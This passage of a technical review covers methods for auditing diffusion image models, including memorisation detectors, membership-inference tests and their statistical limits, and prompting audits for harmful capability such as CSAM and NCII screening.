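A small fine-tuning set raises the risk of copying but doesn't make it certain. A set of ten images is far below the 330 at which Bonnaire's window closes, yet Wu and colleagues found strict matches for only 1% to 4% of the training images of LoRA adapters. This is probably because adapters change few weights and people train them briefly, starting from a model that already produces good pictures.

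### The gap between prompted and unprompted predictions

In 2024 Yuxin Wen and colleagues proposed the signal that most later work builds on. At each step the sampler already computes the predicted noise with the prompt p and with an empty prompt ∅, so measuring the size of the difference costs almost nothing extra:

D_t = ‖ε_θ(z_t, p) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)‖

A large value means that the prompt is steering the image unusually hard.

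Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain why this works, assuming predictions like those of the perfect denoiser. At the first step the input is pure noise. Without a prompt, the network's estimate of the final image is close to μ, the average of the training set. With a memorised caption, the estimate is already close to the training image x*. Guidance then exaggerates the difference and gives approximately

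μ + η·(x* − μ)

where η is the guidance scale, typically 7.5. The sampler mixes this into the latent for the next step. Both predictions use that latent, so the training image starts to influence the unprompted prediction too, and by the end the two may agree on the copy.

For a memorised prompt, the gap between the two predictions peaks early and then shrinks. An auditor can infer little from a small gap, because the predictions may agree on the training image or on something unrelated to it. In tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, Kim and colleagues found that ordinary prompts had smaller gaps than memorised ones, even though ordinary prompts produced estimates further from the training image.

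### Concentrated attention

The cross-attention weights S_ij give another signal. Averaging them over all image positions gives the share of attention a_j that each word receives, and entropy measures how widely it is spread:

H = −Σ a_j·log a_j

Jie Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that memorised prompts concentrate attention on a few tokens, especially the marker that ends the prompt, and they used this pattern to build a detector. Tokens are words or parts of words, and Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 of them. Entropy measures how widely attention is spread across these tokens, from 0 when it is all on one token to log 77, or about 4.3, when it is spread evenly.

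Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace much of the memorisation to the text encoder. CLIP's training optimises only the vector for the end marker, which summarises the whole prompt. Early versions of Stable Diffusion fill the prompt's unused token positions with more end markers. Every previously reported memorised prompt has fewer than 40 tokens, so the denoising network receives more than 30 near-copies of the summary.

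They tested this by blanking out parts of the encoded prompt and comparing the result with the original output. The SSCD similarity was 0.04 when they kept only the vectors for the prompt's words, and 0.42 when they blanked those out and kept the end marker and padding. Exact copying is much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses different padding, but its developers had also removed duplicates from the training data.

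Attention to the end marker is a poor indicator of template copies. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, found that in the early steps of Stable Diffusion 2.0, the end marker received less attention for template copies than for ordinary prompts. Attention spiked on other tokens, but those tokens varied from prompt to prompt.

### Sharp peaks in the probability landscape

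One can picture the images a model might generate as a landscape, where height is the logarithm of an image's probability. The network's noise prediction gives the slope, up to a known factor. A memorised image is a narrow peak, so the slope changes quickly around it. Mathematicians measure this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H(x_t, p) = ∇² log p_t(x_t | p)

In one dimension, the log-density of a bell curve with standard deviation σ has a curvature of −1/σ² everywhere. Narrowing the curve from σ = 1 to σ = 0.1 makes the curvature 100 times stronger. In 2025, Dongjae Jeon and colleagues added the Hessian to the prediction gap, which improves accuracy but takes much more computation.

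Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, replace the Hessian with a cheaper measurement of direction. At high noise the landscape curves about equally in all directions, so the size of the gap captures most of what there is to know. At low noise the curvature differs between directions, which is what "anisotropy" means, and size alone is less informative. If the image is memorised, the prompted and unprompted predictions should both lead to it by then, so the prompt only pushes further in a direction the model was already taking. Their score combines the two measurements:

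M = γ_1·cos(Δ_0, s_0) + γ_2·‖Δ_T‖

Δ is the difference between the slopes with and without the prompt, s is the slope without it, γ_1 and γ_2 are weights, and the subscripts 0 and T mark the lowest and highest noise settings. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Both measurements use the same pure noise as input, so the auditor doesn't need to generate an image. At the low setting, the network processes pure noise as if it were an almost finished image, and the researchers can explain only informally why this works.

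Asthana and Belagiannis compare the four methods using one draw of noise per prompt. The accuracy figures for the three older methods come from the sharpness paper, but they timed all four themselves. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Signal | AUROC, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Recall, 1.4 | AUROC, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Recall, 2.0 | Seconds for ten prompts, 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
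| Concentrated attention | 0.846 | 11.6% | 0.848 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Prediction gap | 0.976 | 89.6% | 0.948 | 73.9% | 0.40 |
| Sharpness | 0.987 | 90.8% | 0.959 | 74.0% | 5.40 |
| Anisotropy | 0.994 | 93.5% | 0.953 | 79.1% | 1.10 |

On Stable Diffusion 2.0 the attention detector catches nothing at this false positive rate, despite its AUROC of 0.848.

Drawing more noise samples improves every method except attention. With four draws on version 1.4, recall rises to 94.4% for the gap, 98.2% for sharpness and 98.4% for anisotropy.

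Anisotropy performs only slightly better than the simple gap, and its advantage depends on tuning. The researchers chose the weights for each model using 20 memorised prompts. With both weights set to 1, recall on Stable Diffusion 2.0 was 72.1%, slightly lower than with the gap alone. An auditor would have no memorised prompts for tuning on an unfamiliar model, so the gap looks like the better default.

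### Broken images

Memorised prompts sometimes produce visibly damaged pictures, with harsh edges or broken textures. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the prompt influencing the sampler so strongly that it takes oversized steps and overshoots. Some samplers hide the damage in the finished picture, but they still take oversized steps during generation.

To detect them, the team measures how far the latent moves at each step, δ_t = z_t − z_{t+1}, and compares this with ordinary prompts:

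s_t = | ‖δ_t‖ − μ_t | / σ_t

Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the step size over 50 ordinary captions. If ordinary steps have a mean size of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a step of size 12 scores 4. The prompt's overall score is its highest score at any step.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9995 and a recall of 99.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but only by averaging over eight generations per prompt. With one generation, recall was 90.4%. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with one generation, recall was 84.5% using all the steps and 42.5% using only the first three. The older prediction gap had higher recall on that model, with 95.9% using all the steps and 44.8% using the first three.

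The main advantage is that a provider can run this during normal use. Detection and correction together added about 0.01 seconds to an image that took 1.74 seconds to generate. A regulator could ask a company to log such scores for its own service, since outsiders have no access to its latents.

These signals overlap heavily. Huang and colleagues show that for memorised prompts the step size is roughly proportional to the prediction gap. The gap also approximates sharpness early in generation and is one of the two terms in the anisotropy score. If all four signals flag the same prompt, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

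### Does memorisation sit in a few neurons?

If a few neurons held the memorised images, an auditor could inspect them and a developer could delete them. Two papers reported something close to this. *Finding NeMo* (2024) located individual neurons in the cross-attention layers that seemed responsible for particular copies, and switching them off stopped most of the copying with little effect on other images. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) found that, in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, different groups of memorised prompts led to very similar sets of neurons, and removing them also reduced copying.

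All five NeMo researchers later contributed to a rebuttal, *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025). It applied both deletion methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then searched for other inputs that would bring the images back. After NeMo, the original prompts reproduced 20% of the memorised images, but other inputs recovered 99%. After the second method, the original prompts reproduced none, but other inputs recovered 72%.

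The team limited the search over inputs because a free search might find an input that describes the picture in full, so that the detail comes from the input and not from the weights. Within the same limit, the search recovered almost none of the images that the model had not memorised, and reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took at least ten times as many search steps. This control is good evidence that the deleted images were still in the weights.

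Kowalczuk and colleagues give three further reasons to doubt that memorisation is local. Inputs that trigger the same image are scattered widely, they produce different activations, and the two deletion methods select different weights for the same image. The earlier results still make sense if the neurons found in that work connect a caption to an image without storing the image.

The rebuttal is more convincing, at least for exact copies in this one model. A regulator shouldn't accept a developer's claim to have deleted a memorised photograph just because the original caption no longer produces it.

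### How far to trust the accuracy figures

Nearly all of these results depend on a list of prompts that Webster published, with 500 for Stable Diffusion 1 and 219 for Stable Diffusion 2. The list is not fully reliable. Kim and No point out that only 345 of the 500 prompts are labelled as producing some kind of verbatim or template copy. Some prompts reproduce a training image only from particular starting noise, and others match a training image other than the intended one. Kim and colleagues generated 20 pictures for each of the 446 prompts whose training image they could still get. Only 135 prompts produced any picture with an SSCD similarity above 0.7.

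A detector that flags 93% of the list therefore flags many prompts that rarely or never give a close copy of their own image. Some of these prompts will give template copies or copies of another image, which an auditor would want to find. But the reported recall measures agreement with the list, not the share of real copies caught.

The non-memorised prompts come mostly from a gallery of user prompts, a standard set of photo captions and text written by GPT-4, while many of the memorised prompts are product captions from the web, so a detector might partly be separating two styles of writing. Huang and colleagues found similar step sizes across several sources of ordinary prompts, which is reassuring for their method. A fairer test of all the detectors would use captions of training images that the model hasn't memorised.

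With about 500 innocent prompts, a 1% false positive rate means five mistakes, so these studies provide little evidence about lower rates. In the extraction experiment on Stable Diffusion, about one caption in 3,200 produced a copy. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector would flag around 32 innocent captions for each one that produced a copy. A flag would be far too weak to prove memorisation, but the detector would be fine as a first screen, since generating 500 images for each of 33 captions is far less work than doing so for 3,200.

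Partial copies are harder to detect. The direction part of the anisotropy score has an AUROC of 0.923 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.779 on 2.0, which Asthana and Belagiannis attribute to the 2.0 list being mostly partial copies. The unmemorised parts of the picture make the prompted and unprompted predictions diverge.

Detecting any of these signals also requires the right prompt. Someone who fears that a model has memorised their photograph probably doesn't know what caption it had in the training data. An auditor can estimate Ross and colleagues' local dimension directly for a picture, without its caption, and they report that it predicts memorisation well in models up to the size of Stable Diffusion. But a simple picture has a low dimension whether or not the model has memorised it, so the auditor would need to compare the photograph with others of similar complexity.

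Researchers have studied fine-tuned models much less. Asthana and Belagiannis tested their score on RealisticVision, where recall was 77.8% with one draw of noise. Huang and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that Wen's group had fine-tuned on 200 images, each repeated 200 times, along with 120,000 others. Memorisation was weaker in this model, and most older methods performed poorly. Huang's group tried to correct only the prompts that each detector flagged. The attention method gave exactly the same results as no correction, which suggests that it flagged no prompts. The sharpness method performed better. None of these tests used LoRA adapters, which are mostly what hosting platforms need to screen.

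### Newer models

There is almost no evidence on whether these signals detect memorisation in current image generators. Kowalczuk and colleagues write that more careful curation of training data has reduced memorisation in recent models, and that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts. Asthana and Belagiannis could not test their score on Stable Diffusion 3 because no such list exists for it.

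Kim and No write that researchers have not systematically examined the recent open-weight models Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorisation. An auditor can compute the prediction gap on these models, but will have no tested cutoff for suspicious values until developers publish lists of the models' memorised prompts.

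## Statistical tests of whether an image or a person was in the training data

A membership test can in principle find training images that extraction misses, because it needs neither a prompt that reproduces the image nor a generated image. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) set out the idea for classifiers. One of its datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

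These tests work well on small diffusion models that were trained on each image many times, but they do little better than guessing when checking whether a single image was used to train a large general-purpose one.

### The basic test

The auditor adds noise to the candidate image and measures the model's denoising error, averaging over several noise samples because random variation in a single sample can hide a small difference. The auditor then compares this average with the errors for images the model has not seen. Suppose the tenth-lowest error among 1,000 unseen images is 0.031. Flagging every image with an error of 0.031 or less as possible training data gives a false positive rate of about 1%, and a candidate with an error of 0.028 would be flagged.

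*CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in measuring the error at the noise level of step 100, where it best separates members (images in the training set) from non-members. The error is less informative below about step 50 or above about step 300.

The main weakness of the test is that some pictures are easier to denoise than others. A picture of a blue sky that wasn't in the training data can have a lower error than a crowded street that was. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* measured the problem on a small model trained on CIFAR-10. Even at the best noise level, the errors of members and non-members overlapped by 45%. The basic test found only 7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, although the model had trained on each image about 4,000 times.

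### Errors along a fixed path

SecMI, which Jinhao Duan and colleagues proposed in 2023, tests for membership without adding random noise. An auditor runs a deterministic sampler backwards, using the network's predictions to move an image towards noise along a fixed path. SecMI follows this path to step t, takes one more step, steps back, and measures the distance between the result and the original point at step t. This distance should be smaller for images that were in the training data.

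PIA, from Fei Kong and colleagues, needs only two queries. The first gives the network the clean picture at step 0 and records the noise it predicts, ε_0. The auditor then uses ε_0 in place of random noise to make the noisy picture, and the second query shows whether the network predicts ε_0 again:

R = ‖ε_0 − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_0, t)‖

A small R suggests that the sample was in the training data. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) points out that these tests all measure the distance between the model's prediction at step t and a target, which is what the model should have predicted. They differ mainly in how they choose the target.

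On the CIFAR-10 model, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 7% for the basic test, 10% for SecMI and 26% for PIA. But PIA is sensitive to the choice of step. On a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 416 Pokémon pictures, its recall was 20% at the original default of step 500 and 61% at a step the researchers chose using similar models whose training images they knew. An auditor of an unfamiliar model may have no such models for choosing the step.

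*DIME* derives its score from the perfect denoiser rather than by trial and error. The score combines the reconstruction error with a term for how densely the training images cluster around the candidate. On standard laboratory datasets, it had up to three times the recall of earlier tests at a 1% false positive rate, with as few as two queries.

### What the caption adds

CLiD, which Shengfang Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2024 for text-to-image models, measures how much the correct caption helps the network denoise the picture:

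C = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)‖² − E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

Here c is the caption and ∅ is an empty prompt. The caption should improve a model's noise prediction more if the model trained on the picture and caption together. CLiD compares the predictions with and without the caption to the true noise, so it needs the picture, unlike the prediction gap used to screen prompts, which only compares the two predictions with each other. CLiD also needs the training caption, which a person checking on their own photograph usually won't have.

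### Calibrating for difficulty

An auditor can correct for a picture's difficulty by measuring how hard it is for a model that didn't train on it. The most thorough way is to train many copies of the model, some with the picture and some without. This is too expensive for large models. Dubiński and colleagues put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000.

For a fine-tuned model, the base model is a ready-made reference. The method in *Difficulty Calibration* subtracts the logarithms of the two errors:

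r = log L_fine-tuned − log L_base

Suppose a street scene from the fine-tuning data has an error of 0.090 in the base model and 0.081 after fine-tuning, while a blue sky from outside that data has an error of 0.020 in both. Raw error would wrongly identify the sky as the training image because its error is lower. The calibrated score, the natural log of the fine-tuned error divided by the base error, is −0.105 for the street and 0 for the sky, so the lower score correctly identifies the street.

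The same work also includes a correction for auditors who don't have a base model. A hard picture tends to be hard at every noise level, but training on it mainly affects the error at some levels. The auditor takes the log error at a middle noise level and subtracts the average of the log errors at a higher and a lower one. If the three values, in order of noise level, are −2.0, −2.7 and −3.0, the score is −2.7 − (−2.5) = −0.2. An easier picture with all three values lower by 1 would get the same score. On the CIFAR-10 model, this correction raised recall to 62%, twice that of the best earlier test, a variant of PIA.

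The most informative noise level depends on how the developer trained the model. In small models trained with flow matching, a newer method related to diffusion, the best level changed depending on whether the loss measured errors in the clean image, the noise, or a mixture of the two. In the models whose loss used the mixture, SecMI with its default settings found only 5% to 6% of members, while the self-calibrated test found about 81%. Settings that work on Stable Diffusion 1 may therefore fail on a newer generator.

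### Why the early scores misled

Many early evaluations made the task too easy. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, identify two faults. Some evaluations used small models trained on each image hundreds of times, while a large model may be trained on most of its images only once or twice. Others took members and non-members from different collections, so a test could succeed by telling the collections apart.

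They reran the tests with better-matched images, using 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members each time. They also trained an ordinary image classifier to separate the two groups using only the images, without querying the diffusion model. They then tested the classifier on a fresh set of the same size.

| Model | Source of non-members | SecMI recall at 1% false positives | PIA recall at 1% false positives | Classifier that never queries the model: recall / false positives |
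|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A different collection | 28.9% | 31.2% | 90% / 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The same collection | 1.3% | 1.3% | 46% / 39% |
| CommonCanvas-XL | A fairly similar collection | 0.9% | 1.2% | 88% / 16% |
| Kohaku-XL | The same collection | 1.2% | 0.8% | 42% / 31% |

The first two rows are for the same model. Changing only the comparison images cut recall from about 30% to 1.3%. Random flagging would give 1%.

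Tests that use gradients, which show how each weight would change if the model trained on the image, seemed to do better. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with matched images, one such test found 70% of members but also flagged 27% of non-members. On Kohaku-XL, it found 57% of members and flagged 42% of non-members, which is no more informative than the classifier that never queried the model.

The Kohaku-XL result also shows how hard it is to match member and non-member images. Liang and You drew members and non-members at random from the two parts of a single dataset, yet the classifier flagged 42% of one group and 31% of the other. With 2,500 images in each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

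Later work supports the main finding. Dubiński and colleagues tried four tests on eight larger models, using images from the official test sets as non-members. Average recall at a 1% false positive rate was between 1.0% and 2.2%, and the best result for any test on any model was 5.6%. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, still describe most such tests as near random on unbiased benchmarks. The calibrated tests of 2026 may be better, but their main experiments cover fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion and small models trained for thousands of passes. These experiments don't show that the tests can detect whether an image was in a large model's original training data.

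Testing from generated images alone is even harder. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026) notes that a black-box test adapted from an older kind of image generator was much less effective on diffusion models because they generate images in many steps.

### How much one flag should change an auditor's mind

An auditor can use a test's recall and false positive rate to calculate the odds that a particular flagged picture was in the training data. Recall divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the test flags members than non-members. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a flag.

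A test with 5% recall at a 1% false positive rate is five times as likely to flag a picture that was in the training data as one that wasn't. If the odds that a picture was in the data were 1 to 10 beforehand, a flag raises them to 5 to 10, or 1 to 2. This raises the probability from about 9% to 33%, so the picture is still more likely not to have been in the data. That test is about as good as the best single result Dubiński and colleagues found. With SecMI's 1.3% recall on matched images, a flag raises odds of 1 to 10 to only about 1 to 8.

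If the test doesn't flag the picture, the auditor learns almost nothing. The test fails to flag 95% of members and 99% of non-members, so this result multiplies the odds of membership by 0.95/0.99, moving them from 1:10 to about 1:10.4. A developer can't use such a result to show that a picture was absent from the training data.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several tests is valid only if the tests' mistakes are independent, and tests built on the same denoising error will often make the same mistakes. Multiplying the ratios for two flagged pictures from one photo shoot raises a similar problem, because a test may be wrong about both for the same reason.

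### Can such a test prove anything?

All these ratios are valid only if the auditor knows the false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can know this rate for a large commercial model.

The relevant false-positive rate is how often the test would flag a particular picture if the developer had trained the same model without it. To measure this, the auditor would have to train the model repeatedly on all the training data except that picture. The auditor doesn't know what data the developer used, and couldn't afford the repeated training even if they did.

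Auditors measure the false positive rate on other pictures that the model hasn't seen, but the rate for the picture being tested can be different. Suppose that half of the models trained without a certain photograph happen to give it a low error, which auditors would read as a sign that it was in the training data. If every comparison picture always gets a high error, the measured false positive rate is zero, but the true rate for this photograph is 50%.

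Choosing comparison pictures is also difficult. Pictures published after the model's training were certainly not in the training data, but their subjects and style may differ from those of earlier pictures. Comparing candidates from just before the cutoff date with pictures from just after it reduces that difference, but works only for candidates from that short period. The developer may also have collected the relevant website a year earlier, in which case none of the candidates was in the training data.

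Unpublished drafts seem a better comparison because the creator made them at the same time as the published work, but Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes what other people put online. They imagine J.K. Rowling picking her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on Wikipedia and news articles but not the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to an unused name such as "Leo Osborne". Other people may also restage or imitate a well-known photograph, so a model could denoise it unusually well without having trained on it.

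Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already described a related problem. They found that membership tests often flag examples the model never trained on if they closely resemble a training example. In their scenario, an auditor presents a test to a judge, and the accused company discredits it by showing that it wrongly flags such examples. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of them it trained on.

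The argument is convincing when the test would be the main evidence against a developer, but it matters less when a regulator only needs a reason to demand the training records. Even a likelihood ratio of 5 might help an authority decide which of several complaints to pursue first, if the comparison pictures are reasonable.

### Adding randomness before publication

Besides extraction, Zhang and colleagues accept tests in which the owner made a random choice before publishing.

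One way is to plant a canary, a meaningless random mark that the owner picks from a large set and adds to the work. Later the auditor measures how familiar the model finds every mark in the set, including those the owner didn't use, and ranks them. If the model did not train on the marked work, the real mark is equally likely to have any rank, so

false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible marks and the test flags the model if the real one ranks among the top k. With 1,000 possible marks and a cutoff of the top ten, the rate is at most 1%. Nobody needs to retrain the model or know what else was in its training data. The mark must carry no useful information, or it could influence what other people publish.

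Majhi and Bagchi mention another design, in which the owner makes two differently marked copies of a work and publishes one at random. Suppose a photographer does this for 20 photographs, tossing a coin for each. If the model was trained on none of them, the published copy should get the higher familiarity score about ten times. The chance of this happening 16 or more times is about 0.6%.

Owners can also watermark their work, which in effect spreads a random key across all of it. Zhang and colleagues describe this mainly for text, where a test can detect training even when only 5% of the text carries the watermark.

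These methods give a false positive rate that a developer would find hard to dispute, but they protect only future work. They can't help someone whose private photograph went online years ago without a mark. Developers could partly solve this by setting aside a random sample of images before training. A regulator could then validly compare those images with the ones used in training, on the same principle that makes the whole-model memorisation test exact.

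### Pooling many images

Dataset inference compares the average score of many members with that of many non-members, which can reveal a difference too small to detect in a single image. If members score 0.1 standard deviations higher, a test with about 1,100 images in each group will typically reach p = 0.01. If they score 0.4 standard deviations higher, about 70 in each group are enough.

CDI, the method of Dubiński and colleagues, applies it to diffusion models in four steps:

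1. The owner supplies the published images they suspect the developer used and an equal number of unpublished images of the same kind.
2. The auditor computes several scores for every image. These include older membership scores, the denoising error at ten noise levels, and the error after replacing the most influential fifth of the noisy latent with random noise.
3. A simple classifier learns from four-fifths of the images which combination of scores best separates the two groups, and scores the remaining fifth. The auditor repeats this until every image has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it.
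4. A t-test checks whether the published images score higher on average.

The number of images CDI needs to detect training varies a lot, and is generally higher for models with larger training sets. For a text-to-image model trained on the COCO collection of about 80,000 images, 70 published images were enough. For a high-resolution model trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, CDI needed about 2,000, though older scores alone would have required 20,000. With 1,000 published images, CDI detected training between 25% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

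Dubiński and colleagues describe these as detections with more than 99% confidence, by which they mean a p-value below 0.01. If the two groups did not differ, a result at least this strong would appear less than 1% of the time. The 99% figure is not the probability that the developer used the images.

CDI needs about a third more images if the auditor can only query the model's noise predictions and can't use gradients. It still worked on some models when over half of the suspected images weren't in the training data. When neither the suspected images nor the comparison images were in the training data, the average p-value was about 0.4, so the test did not falsely indicate that the developer had trained on the suspected images.

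That last check used two random samples from the same test set, and an owner can rarely provide samples that well matched. A photographer's unpublished pictures may be blurred or badly framed, and step 3 trains a classifier to find any difference between the two groups. Zhang's objection therefore still applies. If the groups differ for some reason other than training, collecting more images only makes the false accusation look more certain. CDI seems most suitable for a picture agency that has kept a random part of its archive offline, and least suitable for a person with a dozen leaked photographs.

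Łapacz and colleagues try to avoid the need for unpublished images. They make artificial non-members by having a different type of generator paraphrase each suspected image, and then estimate what share of the suspected images the developer used. On large image generators that aren't diffusion models, the estimates were typically off by about 0.06 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the one diffusion model they tested, the error averaged 0.22 to 0.28 with 1,000 images. It was below 0.1 with genuine held-out images, so the artificial ones seem to be the weak point. The team also left out the case where the true share is zero, as it would be for an innocent developer.

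### Small fine-tuning sets

Membership tests work much better on fine-tuned models. *Difficulty Calibration* compares CLiD, which used the correct captions, with the base-model method, which used none, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on three collections. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Fine-tuning images | CLiD, 15 queries | Base-model calibration, 2 queries | Base-model calibration, 20 queries |
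|---|---|---|---|
| 416 Pokémon pictures | 64.8% | 90.6% | 96.6% |
| 2,500 COCO photographs | 44.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 Flickr photographs | 47.1% | 96.9% | 99.8% |

With 96.6% recall at a 1% false positive rate, the test has a likelihood ratio of about 97, so a positive result raises the odds of membership in the training data from 1 to 10 to nearly 10 to 1. The model was trained on each image roughly 18 times or more, far more than in ordinary pre-training, and this probably explains much of the test's success.

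Detection is much harder without the base model. Even on an easier task, with longer training on the COCO and Flickr photographs, the best method that used only the fine-tuned model found only about 30% of the members in those two collections.

Base-model calibration also suits hosting platforms because it measures only what fine-tuning changed, so it won't flag an image merely because the base model was trained on it. An organisation that may lawfully hold known abuse images could use it to check whether an uploader trained a model on one of them, without generating any images.

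Results are likely to be weaker in practice. These experiments updated the whole denoising network, and LoRA adapters change much less. The non-members came from a random split of the same collection, which a platform wouldn't have. The Pokémon test had only 417 non-members, so a 1% false positive rate means about four mistakes. Near neighbours are also a bigger problem when the training set is narrow. An adapter trained on 20 photographs of one woman will probably denoise other photographs of her better too, and an auditor could easily mistake these for training images.

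Zhang's argument is weaker here because retraining an adapter takes little compute. An auditor could train hundreds of adapters on similar images without the suspected one and see how often the test still flags that image. They would have to guess what else the uploader used, but they could try many plausible guesses and report the highest false positive rate.

### Asking about a person instead of an image

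Someone who suspects that a model was trained on photographs of them may not know which ones the developer used. In *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) propose identity inference, which tests whether any picture of a given person was in the training data.

The auditor collects several photographs of the person, covers parts of the face, adds noise and lets the model reconstruct each picture. At every step they measure the distance between the reconstruction and the original. They then combine the average distance μ and its typical variation across steps σ into a score:

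S = exp(−(μ + σ))

A perfect, steady reconstruction scores 1. The method reports that the person was in the training data if the score is at least 0.5.

Vora and colleagues trained three kinds of diffusion model on two sets of celebrity and news photographs, then tested whether they could tell if a person was in the training data. With eight photographs per person, the test worked best on a latent diffusion model, the same general design as Stable Diffusion. Accuracy was 92% and AUROC 0.90 on LFW, which has about 13,000 photographs, compared with 78% and 0.74 on CelebA, which has about 203,000. More photographs per person generally improved accuracy.

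It isn't clear that the experiment tested identity inference. The paper describes splitting the data by image in one place, which would allow the same person to appear in both the training and held-out sets, and by person in another. If the split was by person and the team held back no photographs of the "training" people, every photograph of them was in the training data, and the result would show only that testing eight training images works better than testing one. The paper also gives inconsistent accuracy figures for one model type, just above guessing in the text and 82% in the results table.

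LFW is also poorly suited to this purpose because only 1,680 of its 5,749 people appear in more than one photograph, so tests with eight photographs must rely on a small, heavily photographed group. The score uses raw reconstruction distances and doesn't correct for difficulty, so a person photographed against plain backgrounds could score higher whether or not they were in the training data. Vora and colleagues don't report recall at a low false positive rate.

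A person who suspects that a fine-tuned model was trained on their photographs could get a fairer test by comparing it with its base model. The auditor would measure how much fine-tuning lowered the error on photographs of that person that are unlikely to have been in the training set, and compare this with the drop for other people of similar age and appearance in similar settings. A much larger drop for that person would suggest that the uploader trained on pictures of them, even if the auditor had none of those pictures.

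## Testing for harmful capability by prompting, and with stand-in concepts

An auditor can test what a model can produce by prompting it and looking at the images, which requires only black-box access. A harmful image proves that the model can make one, but not that anyone tuned the model for harm. Finding no harmful images is much weaker evidence that the model can't make them.

### The standard audit

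The auditor writes a set of prompts, or has a program search for more effective ones, and generates several images from each. A classifier or a human reviewer labels the images, and the auditor reports the share that are harmful. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models this way and found that they produced sexual, violent and personally sensitive images on request. Mai and colleagues describe an audit of 155 face-swap services in which testers directly requested swaps into nude images, and about 70% of the services complied.

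A harmful share of 1% may sound low, but anyone can keep generating. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, therefore convert the share r into the number of queries Q that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. Q is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If r is 20%, Q is 14. If r is 1%, Q is 299. For small shares, Q is roughly 3/r.

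The auditor needs just as many images to have the same chance of seeing a harmful one. If r is 0.03%, Q is about 10,000. Generating that many images takes about five hours at the 1.74 seconds per image that Huang's group measured, and a determined person might well wait that long. An audit of 200 images would find no harmful ones 94% of the time.

### Where prompting goes wrong

Many adapters reliably produce their subject only when the prompt contains a particular word from the training captions. An auditor who doesn't know that word may see little more than the base model's ordinary output, and Mai and colleagues warn that the maker of a harmful adapter may not have chosen an obvious word. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that testers' prompts may not resemble what offenders type, and that fixed sets of test prompts soon go out of date.

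Classifier mistakes distort the result too. If a classifier has recall R and false positive rate F, the share it reports is

r·R + (1 − r)·F

Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 methods of detecting children in pictures from the web. On the larger of their two test sets, the best method that used only the image had a recall of 87.9% and a false positive rate of 10.9%. At that false positive rate, an audit of a model that never produced the target would still report it in 10.9% of images.

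The error rates may differ again on generated images, and the auditor can't know them without labelling some of those images by hand. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) found that an early example, the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, let some sexual images through and blocked innocent pictures, including some of a "system clock". The filter blacked out 1.76% of all the images in that dataset, but this figure alone doesn't show how many were blocked correctly. A researcher named Kumar also told the German science news service idw that detectors built to recognise nudity don't detect offensive text inside an image.

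Computing costs are high, but a large platform could probably afford them. Kale and colleagues write that people create and upload thousands of models, apps and services every day. If a platform received 5,000 adapters a day and generated 1,000 images from each, it would need about 100 GPUs running continuously. Reviewing the results is harder, because even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of the five million images, reviewers would have 50,000 false alarms a day on top of the harmful images.

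Kale and colleagues cite trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks to reviewers exposed to CSAM. Blurring images and automating the search for prompts can reduce exposure, but Kale and colleagues think image generators still need human testers, because unusual prompts can produce results that automated tools don't predict.

The legal ban on generating CSAM usually rules out testing for it by prompting, so developers either test harmless substitutes or skip this testing, as Kale and colleagues report. With NCII, sampling from a suspect model may create new intimate images of the person the audit is supposed to protect.

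### What a clean result means after concept removal

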